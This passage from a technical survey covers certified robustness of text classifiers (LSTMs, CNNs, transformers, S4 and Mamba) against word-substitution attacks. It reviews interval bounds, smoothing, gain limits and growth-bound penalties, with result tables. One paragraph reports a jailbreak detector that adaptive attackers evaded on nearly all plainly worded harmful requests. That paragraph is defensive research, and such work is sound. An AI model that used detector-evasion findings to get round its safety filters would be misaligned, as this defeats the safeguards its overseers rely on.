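Jia and colleagues compared three classifiers. A bag-of-words model averages the word vectors, ignoring word order, and passes the average to a small feedforward network. The other two run a CNN or a bidirectional LSTM over the vectors before averaging. The attacker could change any number of words in a review, but the permitted substitutes were fixed from the original sentence, so that one swap could not make others permissible. Jia and colleagues also deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from which they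 drew synonyms, because a network could otherwise have been certified as robust by relying on words the attacker could not replace.

The table gives their results on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. Each cell shows accuracy under attack, then certified accuracy, in percent. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changes and recombines promising variants of the text.

| Training | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
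|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6 / 0.8 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | 34.6 / 3.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 33.0 / 0.0 |
| IBP training | 70.5 / 68.9 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

The two figures in each cell of the bottom row are close enough to show how the models' true robust accuracies compare. The LSTM's is at most 64.7% on these reviews, since the attack succeeded on the rest, and the CNN's is at least 74.2%. So the IBP-trained LSTM has fewer reviews that it classifies correctly whichever permitted substitutions are made. Loose bounds at test time explain at most 1.7 points of the gap.

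Loose bounds during training could explain why the LSTM did worse than the CNN after IBP training. Minimising an inflated worst case restrains the network more than the real attack requires, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the bounds become looser along the LSTM's long computation paths. The other rows fit this explanation. With ordinary training or data augmentation, the LSTM and the CNN differ by only one or two points under attack, which is within sampling error for 1,000 reviews. However, the accuracies after ordinary training are so low that a difference would be hard to detect. The LSTM also did worse than the bag-of-words model after IBP training, so its ability to use word order didn't make up for whatever accuracy it lost through that training.

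Clean accuracy would help interpret the LSTM's score under attack, because an LSTM that had become a worse classifier overall would also score lower there. For IMDB, Jia and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the CNN, which scored 89% after ordinary training and 81% after IBP training. The IBP-trained CNN reached only 86% on unaltered reviews from its training set, and making it deeper or wider didn't help.

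Before drawing the boxes, Jia and colleagues passed each pretrained word vector through a learned layer, which could arrange synonyms so that a box fitted them tightly. Without that layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews. Using full-size boxes from the start of training lowered certified accuracy by about 5 points for the CNN and about 19 for the LSTM. It also lowered the bag-of-words model's by 22 points, so the LSTM's larger drop is not clear evidence of a weakness of recurrence.

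Jia and colleagues also tested whether IBP training prevents an LSTM from remembering earlier words. They trained a one-directional LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The network had to keep the first word in memory until the end, and it reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. This is evidence that an LSTM can learn gates that keep the intervals narrow while retaining information. But the sequences were only 3 to 10 words long, and training got stuck unless it began with many passes on the ordinary loss alone.

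Training with IBP takes two to four times as long per epoch as ordinary training, but the certificates are quick to compute, with 1,000 taking five seconds for the CNN. Bouri and Saoud still used IBP as a baseline in 2025.

### Certificates against a limited number of changes

Huang and colleagues certified only CNNs, but their experiments show how misleading accuracy under attack can be without a proof. They allowed at most δ synonym swaps or typos per text. A box around every position would be wasteful here, since it allows all positions to change at once. Instead they took each sentence x′ that differs from the original x by one change, and moved it δ times as far away:

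x + δ(x′ − x)

The region spanned by these points and x contains every sentence with up to δ changes. They passed the corner points through the first layer, took the smallest and largest results, and used ordinary IBP for the remaining layers.

With so few changes allowed, every variant of a text could often be checked by brute force. A short film review had at most 1,436,026 variants with three typos, while IBP needs only two passes through the network for any text. On these reviews, the adversarially trained model had 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its changes, but brute force showed that it classified only 25.8% of reviews correctly under every combination of three typos. The IBP-trained CNN scored 73.1% on both measures, but its clean accuracy was 74.2% instead of 79.0%.

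For synonym swaps, the gap between accuracy under attack and under brute force was much smaller. Accuracy was 76.8% under attack and 74.6% under brute force with adversarial training, and 77.2% and 76.5% with IBP training. So an upper limit on accuracy from a fast attack may be nearly right for a few synonyms but far too high for a larger space of changes. Huang and colleagues expected their bounds to loosen in deeper networks, and left recurrent networks and attention to future work.

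### Planes instead of boxes

Tighter methods for LSTMs keep track of how a product depends on its inputs. The output step of an LSTM multiplies σ(o) by tanh(c), where o is the output gate before the sigmoid. Over the square where o and c both lie between 0 and 1, this curved surface lies between two planes:

0.38c ≤ σ(o) tanh(c) ≤ 0.20o + 0.21c + 0.171

If both inputs depend on the same word, with o = 1 − x and c = x for x between 0 and 1, IBP pairs the largest gate value with the largest cell value and gives an upper limit of 0.73 × 0.76 = 0.56. The upper plane becomes 0.371 + 0.01x, which is at most 0.381, the true maximum. As x rises, the gate closes while the cell value grows, and the plane preserves that relationship.

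*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) claims the first robustness guarantees for LSTMs. The method replaces every nonlinear operation with linear bounds, then substitutes backwards from the output through each time step to the input. This gives linear upper and lower bounds on each label's score as a function of the word vectors. The method can also certify how far one word's vector may move while the others stay fixed, which suits text better than disturbing every word equally.

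Finding good planes takes a lot of computation. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that POPQORN, which runs a gradient-based optimisation for each operation, did not scale to their speech classifiers. Their system, Prover, samples points on the surface and solves a small linear program for the three coefficients of the plane. The plane may cut through the surface between the samples, so Prover shifts it by the largest violation to make the bound valid.

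The plane that is tightest on average isn't always the most useful. The upper plane above works well because it touches the surface where the maximum occurs. A flat plane at 0.56 is also valid, but its bound is no better than IBP's. Prover therefore computes several valid planes per operation and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best supports each proof. In an example with a single LSTM cell, the mixture proved robustness when the tightest planes alone could not. Ryou and colleagues tested Prover on images, speech and motion-sensor data, so we can't tell from their results how many film reviews it could certify.

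Instead of following the text step by step, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for invariants, which are statements that stay true at every step. The invented LSTM above has a simple invariant. Its c_t is a weighted average of c_(t-1) and g_t, so c stays below 1 if it starts below 1, whereas IBP gave an upper bound of 1.06 after three steps. A proof based on an invariant needn't get longer with the text. But Ryou and colleagues describe the invariant-based work of the time as limited to plain recurrent networks, without LSTM gates.

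All these methods assume that the altered text has as many words as the original. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni dropped that assumption in 2021 with ARC, a certifier for LSTMs. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), users of ARC define the attack as a set of programmed string transformations. For example, they might allow one deletion and two synonym swaps.

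Reading in order makes it easier to certify an LSTM against such edits. Let H(i, k) be a set that contains every state the LSTM can be in after the first i words of the original with k edits so far. If the permitted edits are synonym swaps and deletions, H(i, k) has three parts: the states from H(i − 1, k) updated with word i, the states from H(i − 1, k − 1) updated with any synonym of word i, and the states in H(i − 1, k − 1) left as they are, because the attacker deleted the word. The number of sets grows with the length of the text times the number of edits, while the number of edited texts is far larger. Each set must still be approximated, and the approximation can loosen along the text just as the intervals do. More recently, *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) also considers edits that change a text's length, and measures them by Levenshtein distance, the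 number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another.

### Are the first words of a text more exposed in an LSTM?

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared CNNs and LSTMs by estimating each word's safe radius, which is how far its vector can move before the predicted label changes. Their CNNs had three layers, with 150 filters in the convolution, and their LSTMs had 256 units per gate. They cut the texts to at most 14 words for one news dataset, 25 for short film reviews, 49 for a second news dataset and 100 for IMDB.

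In the LSTMs, the certified radius was smallest for the first words and increased through the text. The CNNs showed no such trend. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that recurrent models are less robust to changes at the start of a sentence, because the first word influences all later steps and the network amplifies the change.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion very well. The radii are lower limits, and they come from different verifiers, POPQORN for the LSTMs and a related tool, CNN-Cert, for the CNNs. Some of the difference between the architectures may therefore come from the tools. Using one verifier for both would still leave a problem. A change to the first of 49 words passes through 49 approximated cell updates before it reaches the final state, while a change to the last word passes through one. Certified radii would therefore tend to be smaller for early words even if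 the network were equally sensitive to every word. The direct route through the forget gates also makes the influence of early words fade, which would make the network less sensitive to them. Amplification through the other gates could reverse that effect, but a lower limit can't show that it did.

These lower limits are also far below the upper limits that La Malfa and colleagues found by searching for harmful substitutions. With 50-dimensional pretrained GloVe word vectors, the average lower limit for IMDB was 1.8% of the largest distance between two words, and the average upper limit was 95%. The upper figure is inflated because the calculation uses the full distance for any word with no harmful substitute. Even allowing for this, the gap is wide enough to be consistent with almost any ranking of the architectures. The search results are more useful for this question, and comparing how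 often substitutions succeed at each position in LSTMs and CNNs would test the claim directly.

### Transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* that transformers pose their own difficulties because attention multiplies uncertain quantities together and every position depends on every other. Their method was the first designed for transformers and gave much tighter bounds than plain IBP.

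IBP does badly on attention because it bounds each attention weight separately. Suppose two words each have a score between −1 and 1 and a value of 1. The output is a weighted average of the values, so it is always 1. But IBP bounds each weight between 0.12 and 0.88, and so bounds the output between 0.24 and 1.76. For 200 such words, the output bounds are 0.14 and 7.2. Attention bounds therefore also loosen as the text gets longer, though in this example the upper bound never exceeds e², about 7.4. A transformer applies attention once per layer, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the text.

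Jia and colleagues had some success using IBP to train a small model with attention that decides whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 72.4% certified accuracy, close to the 72.7% of a bag-of-words model. The model was not a full transformer, and they did not test an LSTM on this task.

The closest work to a direct comparison is on a related problem, reading printed words in photographs. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies two systems that use LSTMs to output the letters and one built on a vision transformer, which predicts all the letters in parallel. As the permitted change to the image grew, the share of inputs certified fell more steeply for the LSTM systems. The paper attributes this to certifiers unrolling the LSTM into one long network, which loses precision with each additional letter. This supports the view that recurrence is harder to certify. But the attacker changes pixels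 rather than words, the systems differ in more than their decoders, and the steeper fall doesn't show that the LSTM systems were easier to fool.

Transformer verification is still an active field and mostly concerns classifiers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers encoders such as BERT, a pretrained transformer adapted to tasks like sentiment analysis, but not the decoders that generate text. Its method looks for the largest distance ε that the input vectors can move without changing the answer. Replacing a word with a synonym whose vector lies within that distance therefore doesn't change the answer.

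### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not depend on the classifier's architecture. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) replace every word of a text with one chosen at random from a list of related words, classify the result, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

The proof depends on how much the lists overlap. Suppose every word and its synonyms have lists of equal length. If an attacker swaps "good" for "great", the random variants of the altered text come from the list for "great" instead of the list for "good". If the lists share 98% of their words, the two sets of variants are nearly the same, and the votes can't shift far. For word j, let q_j be the smallest overlap between its list and the list of any of its synonyms. No attack on the text can then change any label's share of the votes by more than

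q = 1 − q_1 q_2 … q_L

The winning label cannot change if its lead over the runner-up is larger than 2q. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound can be derived from the vote shares of the top two labels alone.

The product of the overlaps can become very small in long texts. If the correct label has 95% of the votes and the other label 5%, the lead is 0.90, so q must stay below 0.45. With overlaps of 98%, that allows only 29 replaceable words. A film review can have hundreds of words, so most of the overlaps have to be exactly 100%.

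Ye and colleagues achieve this with the chains of synonyms described earlier, which link "good" to "terrible". If a chain has at most K members, every word in it gets the whole chain as its list, so the lists are identical. In a longer chain, each word's list contains its K nearest members. A larger K makes the proofs easier but the random texts worse. On IMDB, a smoothed CNN with K = 20 had a clean accuracy of 88.5% and a certified accuracy of 65.6%. At K = 100 the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and at K = 1,000 they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

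In the same setting, the IBP methods of Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues certified 79.7% and 78.7% with CNNs. The 79.7% is higher than the 74.2% in the table above, but Ye and colleagues used different synonym sets and a different sample of reviews. Smoothing gained more from a stronger model, reaching 87.4% certified accuracy with BERT, whereas an attack cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, smoothing certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% and 12.4% for the IBP methods.

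Smoothing requires running the classifier many times on each text. Ye and colleagues ran it 5,000 times per text, and each of their certificates has up to a 1% chance of being wrong because the votes are a random sample. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply when the original network is deployed without smoothing.

Ye and colleagues tested CNNs and BERT but no LSTM, although smoothing would remove the main obstacle to a fair comparison. Under smoothing, an LSTM and a CNN with the same vote shares on a text get the same certificate, no matter how many steps the LSTM takes to read it. Any gap in certified accuracy would come from how well each network classifies texts full of random synonyms. The gap would still be little evidence of how either network behaves without smoothing against an attacker who picks the worst synonyms.

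## Mathematical guarantees for state space models

An S4 layer is linear, so it avoids the products of uncertain gates that make an LSTM hard to certify. Interval bound propagation can still give useless bounds if it processes the text one step at a time.

### A state that rotates

Suppose the hidden state is a point in the plane. At each step the layer turns it by 45 degrees around the origin and shrinks it by a factor of 0.99:

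A = 0.99 × [cos 45° −sin 45°; sin 45° cos 45°] = [0.70 −0.70; 0.70 0.70]

S4-type layers usually contain many such rotations at different speeds. Suppose a changed word leaves each coordinate uncertain by up to 1 in either direction, so the possible states fill a square. One step later they fill a slightly smaller square, tilted by 45 degrees. Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, so it replaces the tilted square with the smallest upright square around it, which is 1.40 times as wide as the original. Each later step widens the upright square by the same factor. After ten steps the intervals are 29 times as wide as at the start, while the true set has shrunk to 0.90 of its original width.

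Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) attributes the rotating square to Moore and gives the widening factor for a turn by θ as |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1.41 at 45 degrees. The long-run growth of the true set depends on ρ(A), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of A. The intervals' growth depends on ρ(|A|), where |A| is A with every minus sign removed. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) shows that the intervals can diverge even when ρ(A) is below 1. In the example above, ρ(A) is 0.99 and ρ(|A|) is 1.40.

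### The exact range of one layer

The convolution form of S4 avoids the problem because it skips the intermediate states. Write k_j = C A^j B for the kernel's weight on the word j steps back. If each input x_t can lie anywhere between m_t − r_t and m_t + r_t, independently of the others, the last output covers exactly the range

Σ_t k_(L-t) m_t ± Σ_t |k_(L-t)| r_t

The attacker can reach either end of the interval by choosing the perturbation's signs according to the kernel's, as for the gain, so the interval is exact for text of any length.

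If the input enters the rotating layer through the first coordinate and the output is that same coordinate, the kernel is 0.99^j cos(45° × j), which starts 1, 0.70, 0, −0.69, −0.96. The table shows how far the last output can move in either direction if every input can move by 1.

| Words | Exact, from the kernel | Step-by-step intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 35 |
| 20 | 11.0 | about 1,050 |
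| 200 | 52 | about 2 × 10^29 |

Enclosing the state in a disc instead of a box also stops the explosion, because a disc keeps its shape when it rotates. For 200 words, the disc gives a limit of 87. This limit is valid but too wide, because it is calculated as if every past input pointed along the coordinate that becomes the output.

For word substitution, the worst case can be computed exactly when the model is linear. If a classifier runs one S4 layer over each coordinate of the word vectors and then computes a linear score, that score is a sum with one contribution per word, so the attacker's best choice at one position doesn't depend on the choices elsewhere. For a 20-word text with nine choices per position, computing 180 contributions gives the exact worst case over all 9^20 variants. This method doesn't work for an LSTM, because the effect of a swap depends on gates that other words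 also influence.

A classifier this simple would be poor because each word adds the same amount whatever its neighbours are, so "not" could never reverse the effect of "good". Real S4 networks can do this because they have nonlinear functions between their layers, but those functions mean the range is no longer exact.

### Stacked layers and exact verification

Suppose a first layer outputs the running total of its inputs, a ReLU follows, and a second layer outputs the difference between its current input and the previous one. If every word contributes between −1 and 1, the final output also lies between −1 and 1, because each word changes the total by at most 1 and a ReLU never increases the difference between two values. Bounding the layers separately gives a much wider range. After 200 words, the ReLU's current output lies between 0 and 200 and its previous output between 0 and 199, so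 the bound on their difference runs from −199 to 200.

The kernel bound assumes independent inputs, but the outputs of the first layer all depend on the same words. The ReLU between the layers prevents us from combining them into a single kernel, which would give the exact range. A certifier therefore needs approximations that preserve some of the dependence, such as the planes that POPQORN uses for LSTMs.

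*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies how hard it is to determine exactly whether a state space model that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. This is called the satisfiability problem, and many safety questions reduce to it. For example, to check that a filter rejects every text containing certain suspicious symbols, one checks whether it accepts any text that contains such a symbol.

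The models have layers of the form h_t = gate(x_t) h_(t-1) + inc(x_t), each followed by a small ReLU network. The gate is either a fixed matrix, as in S4, or a diagonal matrix that depends on the token, as in Mamba. The difficulty depends on the assumptions about text length and numerical precision.

| Assumption | Fixed gate | Token-dependent diagonal gate |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, unlimited precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
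| Any length, precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| At most n words | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any length, b bits per number | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer the question for every model. The proof uses the hidden state as a pair of counters. The input text lists the steps of a simple computer program, and the model accepts only if the steps are valid and the program halts, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the halting problem. The proof needs counters that can grow without limit, which real models don't have. A model with a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, so a program could in principle search them all. If the problem is NP-complete, a program can check a proposed text quickly, but no known method finds such a text quickly in every case. PSPACE-complete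 problems are probably harder still. These results measure the size of the input by the values of the limits n and b, not by their number of digits. Alsmann and Lange get higher upper bounds when the limits are written compactly in binary.

Exact verification against word substitution is still NP-hard, even for a single S4 layer, when a ReLU network replaces the linear score. Undecidability isn't a concern here because a synonym attack keeps the length fixed. In the proof of NP-hardness, the layer adds up columns of a table of integers, one column per word, and the ReLU network checks whether the total matches a target. Letting the attacker replace each word with a neutral filler lets them choose which columns to include.

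This doesn't make state space models worse than other architectures. The layer in the proof only adds vectors, which a bag-of-words model also does, and Alsmann and Lange cite similar results for transformer encoders. The results also describe the worst case, so a particular trained classifier may be easy to verify. For practical work, Alsmann and Lange suggest translating the problem for general-purpose logic solvers or accepting a method that doesn't always find the right answer. Interval bound propagation is one such method.

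### Limits on gain built into the model

Another approach is to design the network so that it can't exceed a chosen sensitivity. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, do this for stacks of layers with a fixed update rule. They limit the L2 gain, the smallest γ for which

size of output sequence ≤ γ × size of input sequence

always holds. The size of a sequence is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so this is a different measure from the gain computed above, where every input could move by one unit.

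L2RU computes the matrices A, B, C and D from its trainable parameters, using formulas whose results always respect the limit, so ordinary gradient descent can't violate it. Each layer adds its input back to its output. If the linear part has L2 gain at most γ_i and the nonlinear part has Lipschitz constant at most ζ_i, the layer amplifies by at most 1 + γ_i ζ_i. L2RU multiplies these factors and scales down the network's final matrix to compensate. The definition of L2 gain concerns the size of one output, but because the parts are all linear or Lipschitz, the same product also limits the difference between the outputs for an original and an altered text.

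Massai and colleagues give two sets of formulas that keep a linear system's L2 gain within a chosen limit. The first covers essentially every such system with equal numbers of inputs, states and outputs, but the computer must process the sequence step by step. The second keeps the state matrix A diagonal, which allows fast parallel computation but excludes some systems that satisfy the limit. They trained a model with each set on data from a linear system with an L2 gain of 3. The first model recovered that gain once the limit was somewhat above 3, but the second model's gain stayed well below 3 even with much looser limits.

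They then tested full networks on Cascaded Tanks, a standard task of predicting the water level in a pair of connected tanks. The first version had a test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train, compared with 0.430 and 13 seconds for the second. The L2 gain was trainable in this test, so the result doesn't show how much a strict limit would reduce accuracy.

Multiplying the limits of separate layers can give a limit far above the true gain of the whole stack. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse, each has an L2 gain of 10. The product is 100, but the two layers together never amplify an input by more than 10. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) obtains a tighter limit by passing a matrix of weights from each layer to the next, which records how sensitive the rest of the network may be in each direction.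 Its practical test was also in system identification, which means learning how a physical or simulated system responds to its inputs. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) extends the work of Massai and Ferrari-Trecate to controllers with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, again without covering every admissible system.

Neither L2RU nor LipSSM was tested on text, and L2 gain is an awkward measure for word swaps. The scalar layer with a = 0.99 and b = c = 1 has an L2 gain of 100 on sequences of unlimited length, and it approaches this gain when the input stays constant for a long time. Changing a single input by 1 changes the output sequence by only about 7 in L2 norm. A limit on L2 gain strict enough to certify a few swaps could therefore force the network to forget far more than defending against those swaps requires.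 Growth bounds, which Bouri and Saoud apply to S4 as a training penalty, track individual inputs instead.

### Mamba's changing update rule

Mamba has neither a fixed kernel to bound nor a global Lipschitz constant. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) outlines how to derive a finite constant for signals that stay within a fixed range, but leaves a complete stability analysis open.

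In a simplified first layer where the update depends only on the current word, the highest reachable value of each state coordinate can be computed exactly. Each coordinate follows h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + b_t x_t with a positive a_t, so for any given word, a higher previous state leads to a higher new one. It is therefore enough to start from the previous highest value, try each permitted word and keep the highest result. Bounds on the output may still be inexact, because the output combines several coordinates whose extremes may require different words. Actual Mamba blocks also mix neighbouring tokens before the update, so the update no longer depends only on the current word.

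Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove a bound that holds for texts of any length. They write the update of one coordinate as a weighted average,

h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + (1 − a_t) c_t

where c_t is the value at which the state would settle if the same input kept arriving. (Mamba's released code uses a slightly different input term, which they treat separately.) If every c_t lies between −M and M and the state starts in that range, it never leaves it. Now compare an original and an altered run from the same starting state. Suppose the step sizes Δ_t in the two runs never differ by more than a factor of e^ρ, and the values c_t never differ by more than η. Then the two states always stay within

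η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

of each other. The errors don't pile up because a step with a very small Δ_t barely changes the state, and making that Δ_t 10% larger barely changes it either. With M = 1, η = 0 and step sizes that differ by at most about 10%, so that ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21. The closest earlier bound measured the change in Δ_t as an absolute amount, and grew with the length of the text unless Δ_t had a positive minimum.

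Humphries and Midgley also construct runs that come within a factor of about 2 of their bound when ρ is small, so these assumptions alone cannot give a much tighter bound. However, once Δ_t can double, the bound is no better than the trivial limit 2M + η, which follows from the range of the states. Mamba's selectivity depends on large differences in Δ_t between tokens, so the theorem can help only if a word and its synonyms have similar step sizes.

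They tried the method on two small models trained on one day of order book data, the stream of buy and sell orders at an exchange. Their bounds for whole blocks were more than 100,000 times as large as the changes that gradient attacks found. The true worst case lies between the two, but bounds this loose won't certify many answers.

### From a bounded state to a safe answer

The Lyapunov result of Halloran and colleagues and the bound of Humphries and Midgley for a single coordinate are both guarantees about the state. A small change in the state can still flip the answer if the score is close to the decision threshold, while a large change is harmless if it lies in a direction that the final layer ignores. A guarantee about the answer has to show that every possible score lies on the correct side of the threshold.

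Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, derives both kinds of guarantee for a small linear model that classifies online comments as toxic or not. The constraint is ‖A‖ < 1, where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Training adds the penalty λ max(0, ‖A‖ − 1) to the loss. If the attacker can move every coordinate of every word vector by δ, the half-width r_t of the state's intervals satisfies

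r_t ≤ δ‖B‖ (1 − ‖A‖^t) / (1 − ‖A‖)

with ‖B‖ defined in the same way. The penalised model had ‖A‖ = 0.999 and the unpenalised one 1.091. At the maximum length of 64 words, the formula multiplies δ‖B‖ by 62 and by about 2,900 respectively.

With δ = 0.0001, Thapliyal certified 59% of the correctly classified comments for the penalised model and 41% for the unpenalised one. With δ = 0.001, the shares were 26% and 0.3%. The smaller radius is less than the typical distance between a word and its misspelling, and the larger one reaches only the closest synonyms. A bounded state could guarantee little at the larger radius because the scores of correctly classified toxic comments were on average only 0.14 from the threshold, while the attack could move most scores by 0.11 to 0.18.

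Thapliyal describes the constraint as the exact boundary between classifiers that can and can't be certified, and the interval calculation as exact. The rotating state is a counterexample to both claims. It has ‖A‖ = 1.40, yet its true range stays bounded and the kernel gives that range exactly. The constraint is sufficient but not necessary, and it can force the state to decay quickly. A state that rotates by 45 degrees must shrink to less than 0.71 of its size at every step to meet it, which leaves at most 3% of the original size after ten steps.

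The second half of the paper concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to get a language model to produce harmful content. Thapliyal trained a two-layer S4 detector on the token vectors of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, using the same kind of penalty. The detector flagged every harmful prompt in the JailbreakBench collection across six families of attack templates fixed in advance. It also flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and chemistry. Raising the threshold reduced this false alarm rate to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of the harmful prompts. Attackers who could adapt their wording to the detector evaded it on nearly all plainly worded harmful requests.

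The proof covers the small linear model but not this detector, which has nonlinear components. Logistic regression on the average token vector matched or beat the detector on every measure of detection. Thapliyal presents certifiability as the detector's advantage over logistic regression, but logistic regression is easier to certify because its score is linear. If every coordinate of every token vector changes by at most δ, the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

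## Growth bounds as a training penalty for LSTMs, S4 and convolutional networks

Thapliyal's training penalty needs only the norm of the state matrix, but it suits only linear models. Bouri and Saoud developed a penalty that works for LSTMs, S4 and CNNs. It computes upper limits on some of the network's derivatives and makes those limits small, without searching for harmful synonyms during training or carrying intervals through the whole text.

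### The growth bound matrix

Let F be a function that takes n numbers and returns m numbers, such as one layer of a network. A growth bound matrix (GBM) for F is an m × n table M with

|∂F_i/∂x_j| ≤ M_ij for every permitted input x

The entry M_ij limits how strongly input coordinate j can move output coordinate i. By the mean value theorem, changing the input from x to x + δ then changes each output by a limited amount:

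|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ M_i1 |δ_1| + M_i2 |δ_2| + … + M_in |δ_n|

For example, if a row of M is (0.2, 0.5) and a swap moves the two input coordinates by 0.1 and 0.3, the corresponding output moves by at most 0.17. The limit holds for swaps of any size, because M covers every input between the two word vectors.

Training minimises

(1 − β) × ordinary loss + β × Σ M_ij

where the sum runs over the whole matrix and β sets the trade-off between accuracy and low sensitivity.

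Bouri and Saoud point out that M describes each direction separately, whereas a Lipschitz constant is a single number for all of them. They also state that the largest entry of M is a Lipschitz constant when changes are measured by the size of their largest coordinate. This is false for F = x_1 + x_2, where both entries of M are 1 but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2. The correct constant is the largest row sum. The mistake doesn't affect training, which uses the sum of all entries, but a certificate based on the largest entry could be wrong.

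### Computing the matrix for each architecture

For a CNN, F maps the word vectors all the way to the pooled features. ReLU never amplifies a change, and max-pooling passes on the response of only one window. So M_ij is the largest absolute weight that filter i gives to coordinate j of the word vector at any position in its window.

This limit is valid but loose when many words change. Suppose a three-word filter gives one coordinate the weight w at each of its three positions, and the attacker moves that coordinate by 1 in all 200 words of a review. The pooled feature can move by at most 3w, since each window covers only three words, but the inequality sums the changes over all 200 words and gives a limit of 200w.

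For S4, F is a single step. Its inputs are the current word and the previous state, and its output is

y_t = CA h_(t-1) + (CB + D) x_t

The derivatives of a linear function are constant, so the entries of M are the absolute values of the entries of CA and CB + D.

The LSTM also gets a one-step matrix, with the current word, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state as inputs and h_t as output. Write z_o, z_f and z_i for the inputs to the sigmoids of the three gates, and z_g for the input to the tanh that produces the new content. With one coordinate of each kind, the derivative with respect to the current word is

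∂h_t/∂x_t = W_o σ′(z_o) tanh(c_t) + σ(z_o) tanh′(c_t) · ∂c_t/∂x_t

∂c_t/∂x_t = W_f σ′(z_f) c_(t-1) + W_i σ′(z_i) g_t + W_g σ(z_i) tanh′(z_g)

These values depend on the input, so Bouri and Saoud bound them with intervals. They start with the permitted ranges of the word vector and the states, then compute a range for each z, each slope, the cell state, and finally the whole derivative, in that order. M_ij is the largest absolute value in the derivative's range.

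As with interval bound propagation (IBP), the ranges don't account for how the factors depend on each other. In an invented example, every weight in the cell is 1, every bias is 0, and the word, the hidden state and the old cell state each lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds ∂h_t/∂x_t at 1.44, but the derivative's largest actual value is about 0.45.

The published formula also adds slack to the bound. Apart from the routes through h_(t-1), each output coordinate depends only on the same coordinate of the old cell state, so its derivatives with respect to the other coordinates are zero. The formula gives all these derivatives, zero or not, the same positive limit. If the code does the same, an LSTM with 64 coordinates counts the direct route through the cell state 64 times, and the penalty pushes too strongly toward closing the forget gates.

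For the CNN and S4, the matrix depends only on the weights, not on the text, label or synonym sets, so the penalty is a form of weight decay. None of the three matrices includes the final layer that turns features into label scores. Halving a ReLU network's filter weights and biases and doubling its final layer's weights would therefore halve the penalty without changing any score.

That makes the size of M poor evidence of robustness. With the penalty, the sum of its entries fell from 10,475 to 4,010 for the CNN, from 7,375 to 4,219 for S4 and from 96.5 to 45.3 for the BiLSTM (bidirectional LSTM). Rescaling could produce such reductions without making any answer more robust, but it couldn't improve accuracy under attack, so the attack results are better evidence.

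### CNN and BiLSTM under attack

Bouri and Saoud tested CNN and BiLSTM classifiers on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions and answers to be sorted into ten topics. They ran three attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. PWWS is a greedy attack that chooses word swaps by how important each word is and how far the swap moves the model's output. The other two, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), each improve a whole population of candidate texts.

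Their comparison omits a strong earlier defence, which Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, call FTML. It changes the word vectors instead of the network. For each word in a training text, it adds to the loss

average distance to the word's synonyms − average of min(distance to a random word, α) + α

so synonyms move together and other words move apart until they are α away. In terms of the inequality above, FTML makes the changes δ smaller and the GBM penalty makes M smaller.

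The tables combine results from both papers. Each cell shows the accuracy of the CNN and then the BiLSTM, in percent. ATFL and ASCC are forms of adversarial training that generate attacks with gradients to save time. SEM gives synonyms the same code before they enter the network.

IMDB:

| Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic algorithm | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 / 89.1 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 0.3 |
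| IBP | 81.7 / 77.6 | 75.9 / 67.5 | 76.0 / 67.8 | 75.9 / 67.6 |
| ATFL | 85.0 / 85.1 | 63.6 / 72.2 | 66.8 / 75.5 | 64.7 / 74.0 |
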